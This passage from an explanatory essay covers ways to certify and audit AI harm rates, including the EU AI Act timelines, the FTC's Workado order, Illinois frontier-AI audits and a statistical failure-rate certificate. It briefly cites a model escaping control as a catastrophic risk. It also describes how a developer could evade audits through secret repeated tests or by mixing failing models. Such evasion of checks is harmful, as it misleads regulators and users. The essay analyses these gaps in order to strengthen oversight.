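These duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The duties don't apply to an ordinary chatbot unless its intended purpose makes it high-risk.

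American advertising law applies to the claims a company makes. The FTC, the federal agency that polices deceptive advertising, took action against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* reports that Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but independent testing found it right only 53% of the time on general text. The FTC alleged that the company had trained the model for academic writing but sold it for everything else. The final order bars Workado from making claims about how well such products work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them.

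The order binds only Workado, but the law behind it covers deceptive claims by any company. By the same standard, a company that advertises its chatbot as harming almost nobody should have evidence for an upper limit on the number of people harmed when the advert appears. How much evidence the agency would demand is uncertain. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards for AI performance claims are still developing. The Workado case also concerned accuracy, which is far easier to measure than harm.

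In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The annual audits start a year later and apply to developers with revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

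Under the Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors check whether a developer has published and followed a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but they don't count harmed users. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, through routes such as a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control. If a chatbot's bad advice put 30,000 people in hospital one at a time, no single incident would meet that definition. A clean audit would therefore provide no evidence about the health assistant's harm rate.

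### A certificate for a model's failure rate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that no major set of AI rules defines acceptable risk as a number or provides a way to check it. They propose a certificate modelled on aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours.

Their procedure has two stages. First, a regulator publicly sets an acceptable failure rate, δ, and a range of conditions, ε, in which the system has to work. Then the developer tests the model, without anyone needing to see inside it. In their example, a car's emergency brake relies on a model that recognises pedestrians, and the test works roughly like this:

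1. Take a photograph in which the model correctly recognises a pedestrian.
2. Make many altered copies within the range ε, for example with glare or a scratched lens.
3. For each copy, record the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer.
4. Check whether these scores follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation. If they do, use the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would pass a set threshold.
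5. Repeat this for many photographs, average the results, and add a margin for sampling error from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average is likely to stray from the true value.

The model passes if the total is no more than δ. The developer has to repeat the test after any material update.

The best part of this proposal is that someone other than the developer must choose the threshold publicly, before seeing the results. The statistics are less convincing. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality gives a very conservative bound, but they don't say how many more photographs a developer would need as a result. To certify a failure rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence, a developer would need about 1.5 million photographs even if the estimated failure rate were zero, compared with 3,000 for a simple count with no failures. For their own example of one in a billion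 at 99% confidence, the same formula gives about 2.3 quintillion. The aviation figure is also a rate per hour, while the test measures a rate per altered photograph.

Language models' scores often don't follow a bell curve when the alterations are typing errors. Levy and Perl accept that the method can't give a formal guarantee in that case, although its estimates in one such test were within 0.2 percentage points of the truth. They describe the braking example as a proof of concept and haven't yet certified a real system.

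Even a perfect certificate of this kind would limit how often a model fails, not how many people it harms. A failure may hurt nobody, for example because a driver brakes in time, and people can also be harmed when nothing fails. Some participants in the trial by Zhao and colleagues asked relatives for recipes and coworkers for ideas when they had no chatbot to ask. If AI makes people lonelier by replacing such conversations, it does so by giving useful answers that would all pass the test.

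The two rates also have different denominators. If 0.1% of a chatbot's answers are dangerous and failures are independent, someone who gets 1,000 answers in a year has a 63% chance of at least one dangerous answer. The test also leaves out photographs that the model gets wrong before anyone alters them, so a model that often fails to detect pedestrians in clear conditions could still pass.

A developer could use a failure rate to set an upper limit on the harm rate if it could also show that the system harms people only by failing. The harm rate would then be at most the failure rate multiplied by the average number of answers per person. With a failure rate of one in 100,000 and an average of 1,000 answers per person a year, the system would harm at most 1% of people a year. The failure rate would have to be measured on questions that users really ask. It is plausible that an emergency brake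 harms people only by failing, for example by failing to detect a pedestrian, but this is much less plausible for a chatbot that people talk to every evening.

### What a certificate leaves out

Suppose the company behind the health assistant properly obtains a certificate that the assistant harms at most 0.1% of people. The certificate covers only the kind of people in the sample. Workado's detector shows what can happen when a company uses a result from one setting to sell a product in another. An auditor can require the certificate to describe its population, then assume that everyone outside it is harmed. If 2% of next year's users are teenagers and the sample had none, the upper limit for all users rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%. To lower it, the company would have to test the assistant on teenagers.

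An update can immediately make the certificate out of date. The simplest solution is to retest, but a developer that releases a new version every month may not have time to follow 3,000 people for three months after each release. In the meantime, an auditor could replay a sample of recent conversations through the new version. If the update meaningfully changes the advice for only 0.5% of users, and everyone else would fare as before, the ceiling on the share of users harmed rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. This estimate is approximate because users might have replied differently to the new version.

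Retesting also gives developers a way to cheat. A product slightly worse than the limit has almost a 5% chance of passing each test, so a developer that secretly ran 14 tests would have about an even chance of passing at least one. Auditors should therefore require developers to register every test before it starts and report every result.

AI systems may also harm people who never use them. The standard bounds, including those of Kallus, assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. When participants gave up AI and spent more time with other people, those people may have become less lonely too, but nobody measured their loneliness. If they did become less lonely, AI use also harms people whom users spend less time with. To detect this harm, researchers can give the system to some whole schools or towns and not others, then survey everyone in them. Such trials need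 many more participants because people in the same town resemble one another and experience the same local events.

Some harms take longer to appear than a trial lasts. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, differences in people's sense of competence and autonomy did not reach statistical significance until two weeks after the experiment. *Optimising for Flourishing* raises the possibility that people lose social skills over the years without feeling lonelier in the short term. A 2026 scoping review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, treats dependency on chatbots and loss of human contact as documented in some subgroups, but finds that nobody has measured how often chatbots cause them in the whole population.

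Long studies can lose many participants and may not show what caused a harm. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot, but only 37% of them responded again about a year later. People who used it more for companionship had lower wellbeing, but they had chosen how much to use it, so the chatbot may not have been the cause. If a company's study lost the same share of people, its worst-case estimate of the share harmed could not be below 63%, because everyone who dropped out might have been harmed.

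An auditor can put an expiry date on the certificate and state how long the company followed its participants. The company can extend a ceiling on harm from three months to a year just by continuing to follow the people who have the system. But to detect harm that is common even without the system, such as loneliness, it also has to keep a randomly chosen group on the baseline for the whole year, which is difficult when almost everyone has another chatbot on their phone.

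Finally, a company can choose an outcome that makes its product look safe. It might count only hospital admissions when the more likely harm is that people delay seeing a doctor. The usual remedy is to choose the outcomes in advance. Fang and colleagues publicly registered the four outcomes they would study before their trial began: loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists them with the questionnaires that measured them. Registration prevents a company from changing the outcome after seeing the data, but it doesn't prevent a bad initial choice, so someone independent should help to choose.

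Separate limits for each type of injury can also mislead when there are many types. If a company shows that its assistant causes each of ten injuries in at most 0.1% of people, the assistant may still injure up to 1% of people overall. An auditor can ask the company to count everyone who has any of the ten injuries. If none of 3,000 people has one, the 0.1% limit applies to all ten combined.

A company can also sometimes pass a checklist of requirements by combining models that would each fail it. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann et al., 2026) proves that a regulator who sees only a system's outputs can keep out every bad provider and admit every good one only if no mixture of failing models would pass. Suppose a rule allows unsafe answers to at most 10% of teenagers' questions and at most 10% of adults'. One model gives unsafe answers to 15% of teenagers' questions and 1%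 of adults', and another does the reverse. Both fail, but a company that sends each question to one of them at random gives unsafe answers to 8% of each group's questions and passes.

Singh and colleagues regard this as evading the rule, since the company has improved neither model. Whether that matters depends on the rule's purpose, because users actually get unsafe answers only 8% of the time. The regulator could prevent this only by requiring the two rates to total no more than 10%, which would also exclude an honest company whose single model has a 6% rate for each group.
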